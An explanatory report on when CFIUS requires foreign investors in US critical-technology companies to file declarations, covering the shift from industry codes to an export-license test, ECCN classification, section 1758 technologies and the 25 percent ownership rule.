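# Mandatory CFIUS Declarations for Export-Controlled Technology, and Whether They Are a Model for AI Release Triggers

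## How filing with CFIUS became compulsory

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of US government agencies that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. An executive order created it in 1975, and for most of its history filing was voluntary. Since November 2018, some investors have had to report their deals before closing or risk fines of up to the deal's full value. Since October 2020, this requirement has depended mainly on whether the US company would need an export license to send its technology to the investor. Governments that want to examine powerful AI models before release must also decide what should oblige a company to report, and the CFIUS rule is one answer that has been in use for several years.

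### Review and the safe harbor

The Treasury Department chairs CFIUS. Its other members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and two White House offices, one for trade and one for science and technology policy. According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, a full review takes up to 45 days, and the Committee can add an investigation of up to 45 more. If it finds a risk that other laws do not address, it can agree on conditions with the parties or impose them, which it calls mitigation. If conditions would not be enough, it can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it or, if it has already closed, order the investor to sell.

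CFIUS can open a review without any filing, even after a deal closes, which gave parties a reason to file when no law obliged them. Once the Committee concludes all action on a deal, the parties gain a safe harbor, meaning that neither the Committee nor the President will review the deal again unless, for example, the parties misstated something material or broke a mitigation agreement. According to a note on the legal news site JD Supra, filing was voluntary in most instances before 2018, and the safe harbor was the incentive to file.

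A deal that nobody filed has no such protection, and CFIUS can review it no matter how long ago it closed. When the Treasury rewrote CFIUS's rules for February 2020, in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons*, one commenter asked it to set a time limit on reviews of closed deals. The Treasury declined, replying that parties to a closed deal could still file if they wanted the safe harbor. Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, a commentary for companies and their lawyers, cites a July 2025 order that unwound a 2020 acquisition.

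The voluntary system therefore suited investors who expected approval and wanted certainty. It gave investors who expected a refusal much less reason to file, and they might prefer to keep quiet and hope the Committee would not notice.

CFIUS's authority was also limited before 2018 to deals that might give a foreign person control of a US business. The Treasury Department's *Determination and Temporary Provisions Pertaining to a Pilot Program* (2018) objects to that limit because a foreign investor can influence what a company does with a sensitive technology, or learn things about it, without controlling the company, and CFIUS had no power to stop the purchase of a non-controlling stake.

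### What Congress changed in 2018

According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), some policymakers wanted a mandatory approval process for certain deals, and some wanted to use CFIUS to protect and promote chosen industries, which comes close to industrial policy. Others accepted a wider reach for the Committee but wanted its focus to stay fairly narrow.

In August 2018 Congress passed the *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act* (FIRRMA), and on the whole took the narrower course. It stated that the United States should continue to welcome foreign investment, and that CFIUS should not weigh the national interest where national security is not at stake. It also noted with concern that the number of deals CFIUS reviewed rose by 55 percent between 2011 and 2016, while the staff assigned to the reviews grew by 11 percent. Requiring a report on every foreign investment would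 have made that mismatch far worse, so any compulsory filing had to be selective.

FIRRMA extended CFIUS's reach to non-controlling stakes in US companies that work on critical technology, that own, run or supply critical infrastructure, or that hold sensitive personal data on US citizens. CFIUS calls these companies TID U.S. businesses, after technology, infrastructure and data. Technology counts as critical mostly because it is on an export control list.

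CFIUS can review such a stake, whatever its size, if it gives the investor any of these rights: access to technical information that is not public, a seat or an observer's place on the board, or a part in the company's decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data that goes beyond voting its shares. In one of the Treasury Department's examples, CFIUS can review a foreign company's purchase of four percent of a US manufacturer of critical technology because the buyer also gains the right to have someone observe board meetings.

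Congress also introduced compulsory filing, by two routes. Congress imposed the first itself, and it concerns foreign governments. The parties must file when the governments of a single foreign state hold a "substantial interest" in the investor, and the investor acquires a substantial interest in a TID U.S. business of any kind. If the investor is a fund run by a general partner, the state's interest is substantial when the state holds at least 49 percent of the general partner.

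For critical technology, Congress only authorized CFIUS to require filings and let the Committee decide which deals to cover. The technology route covers private investors as well as state-backed ones, but only when they invest in companies that work on critical technology. It excludes a company that is a TID U.S. business solely because of its infrastructure or data. On both routes, the parties can file either a declaration, a short form that Congress intended to be about five pages, or the longer traditional notice.

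### The industry codes

The Treasury has written three versions of the rule that makes filing mandatory for deals involving certain technology. Which version applies usually depends on when the parties signed a binding agreement.

| Agreement signed | Which US companies | Which investors | File before closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 10, 2018 to February 12, 2020 | Critical technology with a tie to one of 27 industries | Foreign investors from every country | 45 days |
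| February 13 to October 14, 2020 | The same | The same, less some exempt groups | 30 days |
| From October 15, 2020 | Critical technology in any industry | Those to whom an export of the technology would need a license, or whose large owners would | 30 days |

Congress had postponed most of FIRRMA's new powers for up to 18 months so that CFIUS could find staff and write rules, but it let the Committee run pilot programs in the meantime. Within two months of the law's enactment, on October 11, 2018, the Treasury published a pilot rule, which took effect 30 days later. The Treasury did not take public comments first, arguing that a delay would give hostile buyers time to rush through technology acquisitions.

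Under the pilot, a company had to file if it produced, designed, tested, manufactured, fabricated or developed a critical technology that it either used in its own activity in a listed industry or had designed specifically for use in one. The Treasury identified the 27 industries by their codes in the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which statistical agencies use to classify businesses. The list included semiconductors (334413) and guided missiles (336414), but also ball bearings (332991), petrochemicals (325110) and research in biotechnology (541714). Twenty-four of the codes were for manufacturing and none were for software, although a software firm could still fall under the rule if it had designed a critical technology specifically for one of the listed industries.

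The Treasury exempted no country from the pilot. It explained in its 2018 rule that investors of concern had become better at hiding behind entities in other jurisdictions, so they could have used an exemption for friendly countries to avoid filing. It also wanted comprehensive information on foreign investment in these industries before it settled the permanent rules.

By the time those rules came out in January 2020, the Treasury had received comments on both the pilot and a fuller draft. Commenters struggled to tell which investments needed a filing, particularly whether a company's connection to a listed industry was close enough. JD Supra's *Proposed Changes To CFIUS Mandatory Filing Requirements* describes the industry test as "relatively subjective and imprecise", especially for companies that had never identified an industry code for themselves or whose work did not clearly fit one.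 This uncertainty was a serious defect because failing to file could bring a fine of up to the value of the deal.

Some commenters opposed any compulsory filing for critical technology. Others wanted to limit it to emerging and foundational technologies, a newer category that Congress created in the same bill as FIRRMA, or to exempt non-sensitive encryption software or the biotechnology sector. Another complaint was that declarations in general put foreign bidders at a disadvantage against American ones, especially in auctions.

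In its February 2020 rules, the Treasury kept the duty to file and, for the time being, the codes, but it narrowed the requirement slightly. The rules exempted certain investors with ties to approved foreign states, companies that already operated under a security agreement with the government to limit foreign influence, funds that US nationals exclusively manage and ultimately control, and some encryption technology. Commenters had also asked for waivers for "trusted investors" whom CFIUS had cleared before, but the Treasury put that off until it had more data. In the same document, it said it expected to replace the codes with a test based on export licensing.

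### From industry codes to export licenses

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a listed item abroad without government permission, usually in the form of a license. Whether a license is needed can depend on the item, the country of destination and the person who will use it. The item may be a machine or the knowledge of how to build one. The Commerce Department's definition of an export, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, also covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. *Deemed Export*, guidance from the California research laboratory SLAC, gives examples such as a foreign colleague reading the specifications, discussing them, or getting hands-on training with controlled equipment. The rule in effect treats the release as an export to that person's country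 of citizenship. Naturalized citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign under this rule, according to the Bureau's *Deemed exports*.

An investor who gains access to a company's unpublished technical information may receive material that the company could not have sent abroad without a license. Export controls already forbid the unlicensed transfer, but they do little about influence. An investor with approval rights over licensing, another of the Treasury's 2018 examples, can shape what happens to a technology without seeing any technical information. Under the CFIUS test, the parties therefore ask whether the company would need a license to send its technology to the investor, even if nobody plans to send it.

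The Treasury explained the change in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register on May 21, 2020, *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). Its main reason was that export licensing already rests on other agencies' national security judgments about a particular item, country and user, whereas an industry code contains no information about the buyer. The Treasury also cited the comments on the earlier rules and more than a year of experience with compulsory declarations.

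The Treasury's remaining argument was about cost. It wrote that companies with critical technology "are already aware, or should be aware" of the export controls on their products, and that they regularly check them when they consider a foreign investment. The phrase "or should be" matters because a young company that has never sold anything abroad may not have classified its products, whereas a defense supplier will have done so long ago. The Treasury had little evidence on how many small firms the rule would affect. Its best estimate was 576, the number of foreign investments under $50 million in 2018, and it acknowledged that this figure was too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. It invited comments on small businesses and received none.

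Commenters generally supported the new test, and most of their requests concerned its exact limits. The Treasury Department answered them in September 2020 in its final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). One commenter wanted the parties to consider only owners with at least 50 percent of the investor, instead of 25 percent. The Treasury refused because an owner with less than half can still have significant influence over the US business.

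Another commenter warned against tying the duty to lists that other agencies can change overnight. A product might become controlled between signing and closing, after the filing deadline had passed, which would put the parties in breach. The Treasury thought that parties could usually foresee such changes, but it changed the rule. In most deals, critical technology is now defined as of the date of the binding agreement. If the State Department adds the company's product to its munitions list a week later, the parties have no duty to file, though CFIUS may still have power to review the deal.

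The new test's effect on the number of filings was hard to predict. The law firm Dechert, in *CFIUS Publishes Proposed Rule to Change Mandatory Declaration Requirements*, expected it to narrow the duty to file. Another firm, Morgan Lewis, warned that investors from countries under tighter export controls might have to file more often. Both can be right, because the test moved the burden from one group of investors to another. A buyer from a country to which the technology can be exported without a license no longer has to file under the technology route, even if the company makes missile parts, while a buyer from a heavily controlled country may now have to file for a product that no industry code would have covered.

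The Treasury had at first refused to exempt any country, because it feared that investors would hide behind entities elsewhere. Less than two years later, it made the test depend on the investor's country. The 25 percent rule is meant to catch investors who hide in this way. If a company is based in a friendly country but an owner from a country that does need a license holds at least 25 percent of its votes, the parties must file. An owner with 24 percent does not trigger the duty unless its holding is combined with that of related investors. CFIUS can still review such a deal, and the Treasury's fact sheet, *CFIUS Final Regulations Revising Declaration Requirement for Certain Critical Technology Transactions* (2020), notes that the parties can file voluntarily to get the safe harbor.

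## Which technologies count, and who keeps the list

Under the technology route, parties first check whether the US company develops, makes or tests a critical technology. If it does not, this route does not require them to file, whatever the investor's nationality. A hospital that only uses a listed instrument, for example, does not have to file on that account. CFIUS does not keep its own list of critical technologies and relies on other agencies' lists.

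### The six categories

Congress wrote six categories of critical technology into FIRRMA, and the Treasury copied them into its rules. The current text is in *Critical technologies* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

| What the category covers | Who maintains it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Arms and military services on the US Munitions List | State Department | Night sights designed for military use |
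| Items on the Commerce Control List, if Commerce controls them for certain reasons | Commerce Department | A transistor that delivers more than 5 watts across a wide microwave band |
| Nuclear equipment, software and know-how under the rules on assistance to foreign atomic energy programs | Energy Department | Know-how for enriching uranium |
| Nuclear facilities, equipment and material under the import and export rules | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A reactor pressure vessel |
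| Select agents and toxins, meaning dangerous pathogens and poisons | Agriculture Department and Department of Health and Human Services | Ebola virus |
| Emerging and foundational technologies under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act | Commerce Department, after consulting other agencies | An automated peptide synthesizer |

For most civilian companies, the main list to check is the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. Only some items on it are critical technologies. An item qualifies if BIS controls it under an international export control agreement, or for reasons of regional stability (the military balance in a region) or surreptitious listening. The United States belongs to four such agreements. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.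 The other three are the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Some products that need an export license are therefore not critical technologies. For example, BIS lists stun guns, shock batons and electric cattle prods in Category 0 of its list, but controls them only for crime control and to carry out United Nations embargoes. A company that makes stun guns for the police may need licenses for many of its foreign sales, yet a foreign investor can buy into it without a mandatory filing on the technology route. The definition also omits items that BIS controls only for antiterrorism reasons.

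Products that come under Commerce's rules but match no entry on its list are labeled EAR99. A US company may still need a license to send them to a buyer on the Entity List, BIS's published list of foreign organizations it considers a risk. That requirement depends on the buyer, so it does not turn an EAR99 product into a critical technology.

The government's *Critical and Emerging Technology List* is a statement of priorities, not the legal definition of critical technology. The 2026 version, which BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* reproduces, accompanied a White House strategy in August and names 14 broad fields, including biotechnology, directed energy and space technologies. Working in one of these fields does not by itself make a company a critical technology business.

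### Classifying a transistor

A company has to match its product's technical specifications to an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) to find out whether the product is on the Commerce list. BIS's *What is an ECCN?* recommends starting with the list's index, reading any entry that looks likely, and then checking each of its subparagraphs. A company that bought the product can ask the manufacturer, and one that is still unsure can ask BIS for a ruling.

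Suppose a small company makes a microwave transistor of a type used in radar and satellite links, and its data sheet gives a peak output of 6 watts at every frequency from 8 to 32 gigahertz. The list has ten categories, and electronics is category 3. Letters divide each category into equipment and components (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). A transistor is a component, so the company would look among the numbers that begin with 3A.

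Entry 3A001 covers various electronic components. Its paragraph b.3 covers discrete microwave transistors, and each line in that paragraph sets its own limits on power and frequency. Line 3A001.b.3.f applies to transistors with a peak output above 5 watts at all frequencies from above 8.5 gigahertz up to and including 31.8 gigahertz. The company's transistor exceeds 5 watts throughout that band, so its ECCN is 3A001.b.3.f. If its output dropped to 4 watts at 30 gigahertz, this line would not apply, and the company would have to check the transistor against the other lines.

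BIS controls transistors under this line for national security, regional stability and antiterrorism reasons. The company makes a critical technology because the national security control comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the regional stability control would be enough by itself. Antiterrorism alone would not be enough for CFIUS. The company has to classify its design and production know-how separately, under the technology group.

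A product's classification can depend on a specification that matters little to the customer. Many manufacturers sell the same thermal camera in versions with fast and slow video, according to a Department of Energy guide to these cameras, and the two versions have different ECCNs. Night-sighting equipment specially designed for military use is on the State Department's munitions list instead of the Commerce list. A company with several products has to classify each one, since one critical technology is enough.

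### The date that fixes the answer

Agencies keep amending their lists, and months can pass between the signing and closing of a deal. Under paragraph (c)(3) of eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the parties judge whether a technology is critical as of the earliest date on which one of the events in paragraph (b) of eCFR's *Applicability rule* occurs: the deal closes, the parties sign a binding written agreement on its material terms, someone makes a public offer to shareholders, a shareholder solicits proxies for a board election, or the holder of a contingent interest, such as a convertible note, asks to convert it.

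In most negotiated deals, the signing comes first. If a hostile bidder has no agreement to sign, the public offer or proxy campaign usually fixes the date. Under eCFR's *Completion date*, a deal closes when the first ownership interest changes hands or the investor's rights first change in a way that CFIUS can review. An investor who buys in stages therefore cannot use the date of the last installment.

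The Treasury's Example 6 applies the rule to a foreign company that signs an agreement to buy 10 percent of a US company, with the right to appoint two of its directors. The State Department then adds one of the US company's products to the munitions list before the deal closes, but the parties still have no duty to file. The same date governs the foreign-government route when the US company's status depends on its technology.

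Paragraph (c)(3) fixes only whether the technology is critical. It does not mention the other half of the test, which is whether an export to the investor would need a license. If a product was already on the list at signing and Commerce later extended the license requirement to the investor's country, the paragraph's wording would not protect the parties.

The rule also lets companies avoid a mandatory filing by signing after Commerce announces a control but before it takes effect. In November 2020, BIS proposed a control on software for designing and building genetic sequences, and it adopted the control in October 2021. Unless another listed product was involved, investors who signed during those 11 months had no duty to file, even if they closed after the control took effect.

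### How new technologies reach the list

Existing control lists cover technology that governments already agree is sensitive. Congress wanted CFIUS to look further, according to David Hanke, who worked on FIRRMA as a Senate aide. He told a congressional commission that cutting-edge technology needed more attention, and so did mature technology that export officials had downgraded as less sensitive but in which US companies still had know-how that mattered for national security (Hanke 2021, *David Hanke Testimony*). Congress called these "emerging" and "foundational" technologies and dealt with both in section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

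Section 1758 directs the President to lead a continuing process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments and other agencies to identify technologies that are essential to national security and are not already in the other five categories of critical technology. The agencies draw on public and classified information, CFIUS cases and the advice of outside experts. They must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect research in the United States, and whether it would keep the technology from spreading. The process must include a period for public comment.

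Once the agencies identify a technology, Commerce decides how strictly to control it. At a minimum, it must require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. It does not have to require a license for certain ordinary transactions, such as when a company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers.

Commerce can also impose interim controls before it publishes a regulation, for instance by notifying a particular company in a letter that it now needs a license. This is faster but less transparent. CFIUS's sixth category covers any emerging or foundational technology that Commerce controls under section 1758. Such a letter might therefore make a technology critical even if it isn't on any published list, and an investor who relied on the public list would have no way of knowing.

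In November 2018, Commerce asked for comments on emerging technologies and listed 45 examples in 14 broad groups, including artificial intelligence, robotics and biotechnology. It received 246 responses. When it asked for comments on foundational technologies in August 2020, it suggested no specific technologies and was still asking how to define the term.

Emerging and foundational technologies proved hard to separate. According to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction*, the working idea was that emerging technologies had no ECCN yet, while foundational ones might have an ECCN but need stricter controls. In May 2022 BIS proposed to drop the distinction and call them all "Section 1758 technologies". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* explains that the change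 made no difference to CFIUS, because a technology that Commerce identifies under section 1758 is a critical technology under either name.

### The temporary category

BIS could already control a new item before giving it a permanent place on the list. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) created a set of temporary ECCNs, the 0Y521 series, in which Y stands for any letter from A to E. With the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, Commerce can use the series for an unlisted item that gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that Commerce wants to control for foreign policy reasons.

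A 0Y521 classification lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States has proposed a control to the relevant international group. Any further extension requires the Under Secretary who heads BIS to determine that it is in the national interest. If the classification expires before BIS gives the item a permanent number, the item becomes EAR99.

The series worked as intended for assemblies used to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. BIS put them in the temporary category in August 2016, and the United States took a proposal to the Nuclear Suppliers Group within a year. BIS moved them to a permanent entry in April 2018.

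Things went differently for software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images. BIS gave it the temporary number 0D521 in January 2020 and required a license for every destination except Canada. The entry covered only software that let a user do all four of these things: pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or house, adjust them for scale, color and rotation, train the network on them, and use the trained network to find more such objects.

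The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. But the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). BIS extended the control twice, but the Wassenaar members never reached consensus, and the control expired in January 2023.

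The software still appears in the table of temporary controls in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, as printed in June 2026. The table also includes an epoxy for hiding components from X-ray imaging, though its classification expired in November 2016. A reader has to check the expiry column to see that neither control is in force.

BIS has since used another method. In March 2024 it controlled some additional cameras under a new number in the ordinary list, 6A293, which it described as temporary while it sought international agreement (*Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components*, 2024).

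### What section 1758 has produced

BIS keeps a running count of the technologies it has controlled under section 1758. By 2026, the count included 46 that the United States controlled with the agreement of an international group and one, the imaging software, that it controlled alone.

| Year | New controls with international agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | |
| 2019 | 5 | Microwave transistors, post-quantum encryption |
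| 2020 | 31 | 24 chemicals, software for making advanced chips, suborbital craft |
| 2021 | 1 | Software for designing and building genetic sequences |
| 2022 | 4 | Software for designing advanced chips, two semiconductor materials |
| 2023 | 4 | Marine toxins |
| 2024 | 1 | Automated peptide synthesizers |
| 2025 to 2026 | 0 | |

The total depends heavily on how BIS counts. It counts each of the 24 precursor chemicals added on one day in June 2020 as a separate technology, and does the same for each of the four toxins, but it counts an entire class of chip-design software as one. Without the chemicals and toxins, the total is 18 in eight years.

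BIS's tally also leaves out relevant controls that it imposed on quantum computers, aerospace technology and chip production in September 2024, in step with several other countries. BIS cited section 1758 as the reason it would seek wider international agreement.

All 46 technologies would be critical even without the sixth category, because BIS controls each of them under an international agreement, which is enough to qualify them under the Commerce list category. The imaging software would also have qualified, because BIS controlled it for regional stability. By BIS's count, then, section 1758 has added entries to the Commerce list, but every technology it has covered so far would have been critical under another category.

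### The argument over delay

The main criticism came in June 2021, when *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021) argued that Commerce had failed to do what Congress asked. Emma Rafaelof was an analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Nearly three years after the law passed, Commerce had no finished list of emerging or foundational technologies and no published method for making one. The expert committee meant to advise it first met under its new mandate in May 2020. The controls Commerce issued in June 2020, on chemicals and laboratory equipment, did not seem to come from its 14 technology groups.

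Rafaelof worried that exports could continue without a license while officials deliberated, and that an unlisted technology would not trigger a CFIUS filing. US artificial intelligence startups raised more than $17 billion in foreign investment in 2019 and 2020, and Rafaelof argued that clear definitions would probably have made some of those deals reportable. The total is a weak guide to how many, because it includes investors from all countries, and the filing requirement depends on whether exporting the technology to the particular investor would need a license.

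Jeremy Pelter, then the acting head of BIS, answered the critics before the same commission in September 2021. He said that people waiting for a separate list had misunderstood the process, because new technologies would go on the existing Commerce list (Pelter 2021, *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter*). By then, BIS had controlled 37 new technologies, 36 of them with international agreement.

Pelter also explained why the work was slow. The agencies that fund advanced research often have no part in export control, so BIS had to bring them in. Precise controls are hard to write for a technology that exists mainly in theory. For many of these technologies, the United States is only one of several leading countries, so a control it imposes alone may just send customers elsewhere.

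Pelter's evidence for this last point came from the satellite industry. In 1999 the United States began treating commercial satellites as munitions, while other countries kept them under lighter rules. The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. Other causes may have contributed, but companies reported that foreign customers were avoiding American parts because of the rules.

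This is a reasonable defense of caution, but it does not explain why the pace fell. BIS has added only ten technologies to its tally since Pelter testified, and only one of them since January 2023. None of the entries covers robotics or brain-computer interfaces, which were among the 14 groups in 2018. Pelter also pointed to the Entity List and controls on military users in China. Those may stop a shipment, but they do not make a CFIUS declaration mandatory when the product itself is EAR99.

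Trade lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2021) that the delay had not stopped CFIUS from finding unreported deals in critical technology sectors, particularly semiconductors. Rafaelof's own paper includes a case that supports their view. In May 2020 CFIUS prevented Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from entering a joint venture with Chinese investors, although Commerce had issued no rule on robotics.

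But the lawyers' point is strongest for deals that give a foreign investor control, which CFIUS can review whatever the company makes. It can review non-controlling stakes only in TID U.S. businesses. If a company has no critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and its technology isn't on any list, CFIUS cannot review a non-controlling stake even if it learns of the deal. In those cases the list determines whether CFIUS has authority as well as whether the parties must file.

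### A list made for another purpose

CFIUS borrows these lists, so it can use the work of engineers, intelligence analysts and licensing officers without employing them. Companies can compare the lists' published limits, such as 5 watts, with a data sheet before they sign a deal. If CFIUS wrote its own list, it could not easily reproduce these advantages, and companies would have to classify the same products twice.

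The disadvantage is that a good reason for leaving a technology off the list can be irrelevant to an investment. If buyers can get equivalent goods from several other countries, an American export control achieves little and costs American companies sales. But a board seat at the US company with the best engineers in that field may still give a foreign investor valuable access to unpublished research and a say in what the company develops next. Hanke described this problem with mature technologies, and Commerce's preference for international agreement makes it harder to solve.

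CFIUS has some influence over the list. Commerce is a member, the section 1758 process uses information from CFIUS cases, and Commerce must report to CFIUS on that process at least every 180 days. But Treasury cannot add a technology alone, and an international group that works by consensus can leave a proposal unresolved, as happened with the imaging software. Since January 2023, a company that makes only that software has not been a critical technology business. A foreign investor can take a minority stake and a board seat in such a company without filing, and CFIUS has no power to review the investment unless the company's infrastructure or data brings it under the rules.

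## Testing whether this investor would need a license

Once the parties know that the US company makes, designs or tests a critical technology, they work out whether the company would need a license or similar approval to export it to the investor or to some of the investor's owners. If it would need one for any of them, the parties must file with CFIUS before closing unless an exemption applies.

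Two investors in the same deal can have different filing duties. Cooley (2020), a law firm, describes a German and a Chinese investor who join the same financing round and each receive a board seat. Under the old industry codes, both had to file. Under the license test, the parties check each investor separately. If the technology needs a license for China but not for Germany, the duty to file may apply only to the Chinese investment.

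### Whom the parties test

Paragraph (c)(1) of *Mandatory declarations* in the eCFR covers five kinds of person:

- someone who could directly control the US company as a result of the deal
- someone who directly acquires a smaller stake with a right that brings it within CFIUS's reach, such as a board seat or access to unpublished technical information
- an existing direct investor whose rights are changing, if the change could bring control or one of those rights
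- a party to an arrangement designed to evade CFIUS review
- someone who holds at least 25 percent of the votes in any of these persons, alone or as part of a group

The parties seldom have to settle whether a stake amounts to control, because a board seat alone is enough to put an investor on the list. eCFR's *Control* defines the term broadly, as the power to decide important matters, whether or not anyone uses that power. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Shifts Focus of Critical Technology Mandatory Notifications to Export Controls* reports that CFIUS has found control where an investor had 15 percent of the shares and one board seat.

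A change in an investor's rights can trigger the duty to file even if no shares change hands. Suppose a foreign shareholder bought 5 percent of a sensor company years ago with no special rights, and the company now offers it a board observer seat. Before the new right takes effect, the parties have to test whether the shareholder would need a license.

### What counts as a license

The parties test a company by its principal place of business, which is broadly where its managers run it, so a company registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Shanghai counts as Chinese. They test an individual by nationality. They treat each company or individual as the end user of the technology, even a holding company that would never use it.

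The approvals that count come from four agencies, and the CFIUS rules treat their standing permissions differently.

| Agency | Approval that triggers a filing | Standing permission that avoids one |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | A license or other approval under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | None |
| Commerce Department | A license under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Three license exceptions |
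| Energy Department | A specific authorization to assist foreign atomic energy programs, or any general one except that in 10 CFR 810.6(a) | The general authorization in 10 CFR 810.6(a) |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A specific license to export nuclear equipment or material | A general license |

The State Department requires approval for nearly every export of arms, and the parties must disregard the exemptions in its rules. A foreign investor in a munitions maker will therefore almost always trigger the duty to file a declaration, unless the investor is exempt.

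### Counting to 25 percent

Treasury's Example 4 shows why the parties have to test the buyer's owners as well as the buyer. Corporation A, which has its principal place of business in Country F, buys all of Corporation Y, a US manufacturer of a critical technology on the Commerce list. A national of Country G owns 25 percent of Corporation A's voting shares. Corporation Y would need a license to export the technology to Country G but not to Country F. The parties must file because of the shareholder from Country G, even though the buyer alone would not trigger the requirement.

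The table changes only the ownership of Corporation A. In each row that ends in "No", no other person triggers the duty.

| Who owns Corporation A | Stake that counts | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| The G national holds 25 percent | 25 percent | Yes |
| The G national holds 24 percent | 24 percent | No |
| The G national holds 24 percent and a sister, also from G, holds 1 percent | 25 percent | Yes |
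| A company from G holds 50 percent of a holding company from F, which holds 30 percent of Corporation A | 30 percent | Yes |
| A company from G holds 40 percent of a holding company from F, which holds 40 percent of Corporation A | 16 percent | No |
| Corporation A is a fund, and the G national supplies 60 percent of its money but owns none of its general partner | None | No |
| Corporation A is a fund, and the G national owns 25 percent of its general partner | 25 percent | Yes |

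Section 800.256 of the regulations, which the Treasury added in a September 2020 Federal Register rule, sets the rules for counting foreign holdings. Foreign holders' stakes are added together if the holders are related, if they have a formal or informal arrangement to act together, or if the governments of a single foreign state control them. Two state-owned companies from Country G with 13 percent each therefore meet the 25 percent threshold, even if they have no arrangement to act together.

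The wording also requires the parties to test each member of a group by its own nationality. If a national of Country F holds 20 percent of Corporation A and that person's spouse, a national of Country G, holds 5 percent, the spouse belongs to a group that holds 25 percent, and the parties would have to file.

For chains of companies, the parties ordinarily multiply the stakes, so 40 percent of 40 percent becomes 16 percent. But a parent, broadly a company that holds at least half of another, is treated as owning all of it. In the fourth row, multiplying would give 15 percent, but the whole 30 percent counts because the G company is the holding company's parent.

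If a general partner runs a fund, only a stake in the general partner counts. The limited partners supply most of the money but usually have little say in what the fund buys. One commenter objected that it is not always clear whether the general partner directs a fund. The Treasury replied that it generally would be clear, and that a general partner who hires a third party to run the fund still directs it.

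A fixed percentage of votes is easy to apply but can miss other forms of influence. An owner with 24 percent of the votes and a contractual right to choose the chief executive may have more influence than a passive owner with 26 percent, but only the passive owner is on the list. Someone who trims a stake to 24 percent to escape review could still fall under the provision on evasion, but CFIUS would have to show the arrangement's purpose.

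### Why most license exceptions do not help

BIS's *License Exceptions* defines a license exception as a standing authorization to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise need a license. Many exporters rely on exceptions instead of applying for licenses, but for CFIUS purposes the parties must disregard all but three exceptions.

In Example 5, Corporation B, from Country G, takes a stake with qualifying rights in Corporation Z, a US designer of a critical technology. Exporting the technology to Country G requires a license, but the exception in 15 CFR 740.4 for shipments to certain countries would let Corporation Z export it there without one. The parties still have to file. Cooley points out that the duty can therefore apply to a company that has never had to apply for an export license.

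The rule may be this strict because an exception covers particular shipments under particular conditions, while a shareholder can influence the company for years. The three exceptions that count depend mostly on the type of product or on whether the destination is a friendly country, which the parties can check without an actual shipment.

15 CFR 740.13, Technology and Software Unrestricted, covers low-sensitivity material, such as the minimum information a customer needs to install and repair a lawfully exported product, technical data in a sales bid, corrections to software, and some mass-market programs.

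Under 15 CFR 740.17(b), part of BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, companies can classify many ordinary encryption products themselves. According to the Treasury's rule in the Federal Register, self-classification is enough to avoid a CFIUS filing if the company has no other critical technology and the investor meets the license exception's other conditions. For more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment and tools for breaking into networks, the company must first submit a classification request to BIS and wait 30 days. A company that expects foreign investment should therefore submit the request well before it signs a deal.

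Suppose that Corporation Y in Example 4 makes only an encryption program that it has properly classified itself, and that Country G is not one of the embargoed countries excluded from the exception. The G national can then hold 25 or even 50 percent without triggering the duty to file. But every critical technology has to be eligible for every person on the list. If Corporation Y also makes a sensor that needs a license for Country G, and no exception covers it, the parties must file.

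A Chinese investor in a company with controlled encryption know-how may trigger the duty to file a declaration even though the company could sell its finished product in China. The encryption exception covers ordinary products for buyers in China. But it covers most encryption technology, meaning know-how rather than software or equipment, only for non-government users outside three restricted groups of countries, and China is in one of those groups.

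The license exception most likely to spare a European or Japanese buyer from filing is 15 CFR 740.20(c)(1), part of Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). It covers exports to a group of friendly countries that includes Germany, Japan and South Korea, but it has many exclusions. According to eCFR's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*, companies cannot use it for items BIS controls for surreptitious listening, or for most items controlled for missile technology reasons.

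STA also does not cover the cameras that BIS gave a temporary number in 2024, or the know-how for designing and producing microwave transistors like the 6-watt one in the previous section. A German company that wants to buy the transistor's maker would have to file if exporting that know-how to Germany requires a license.

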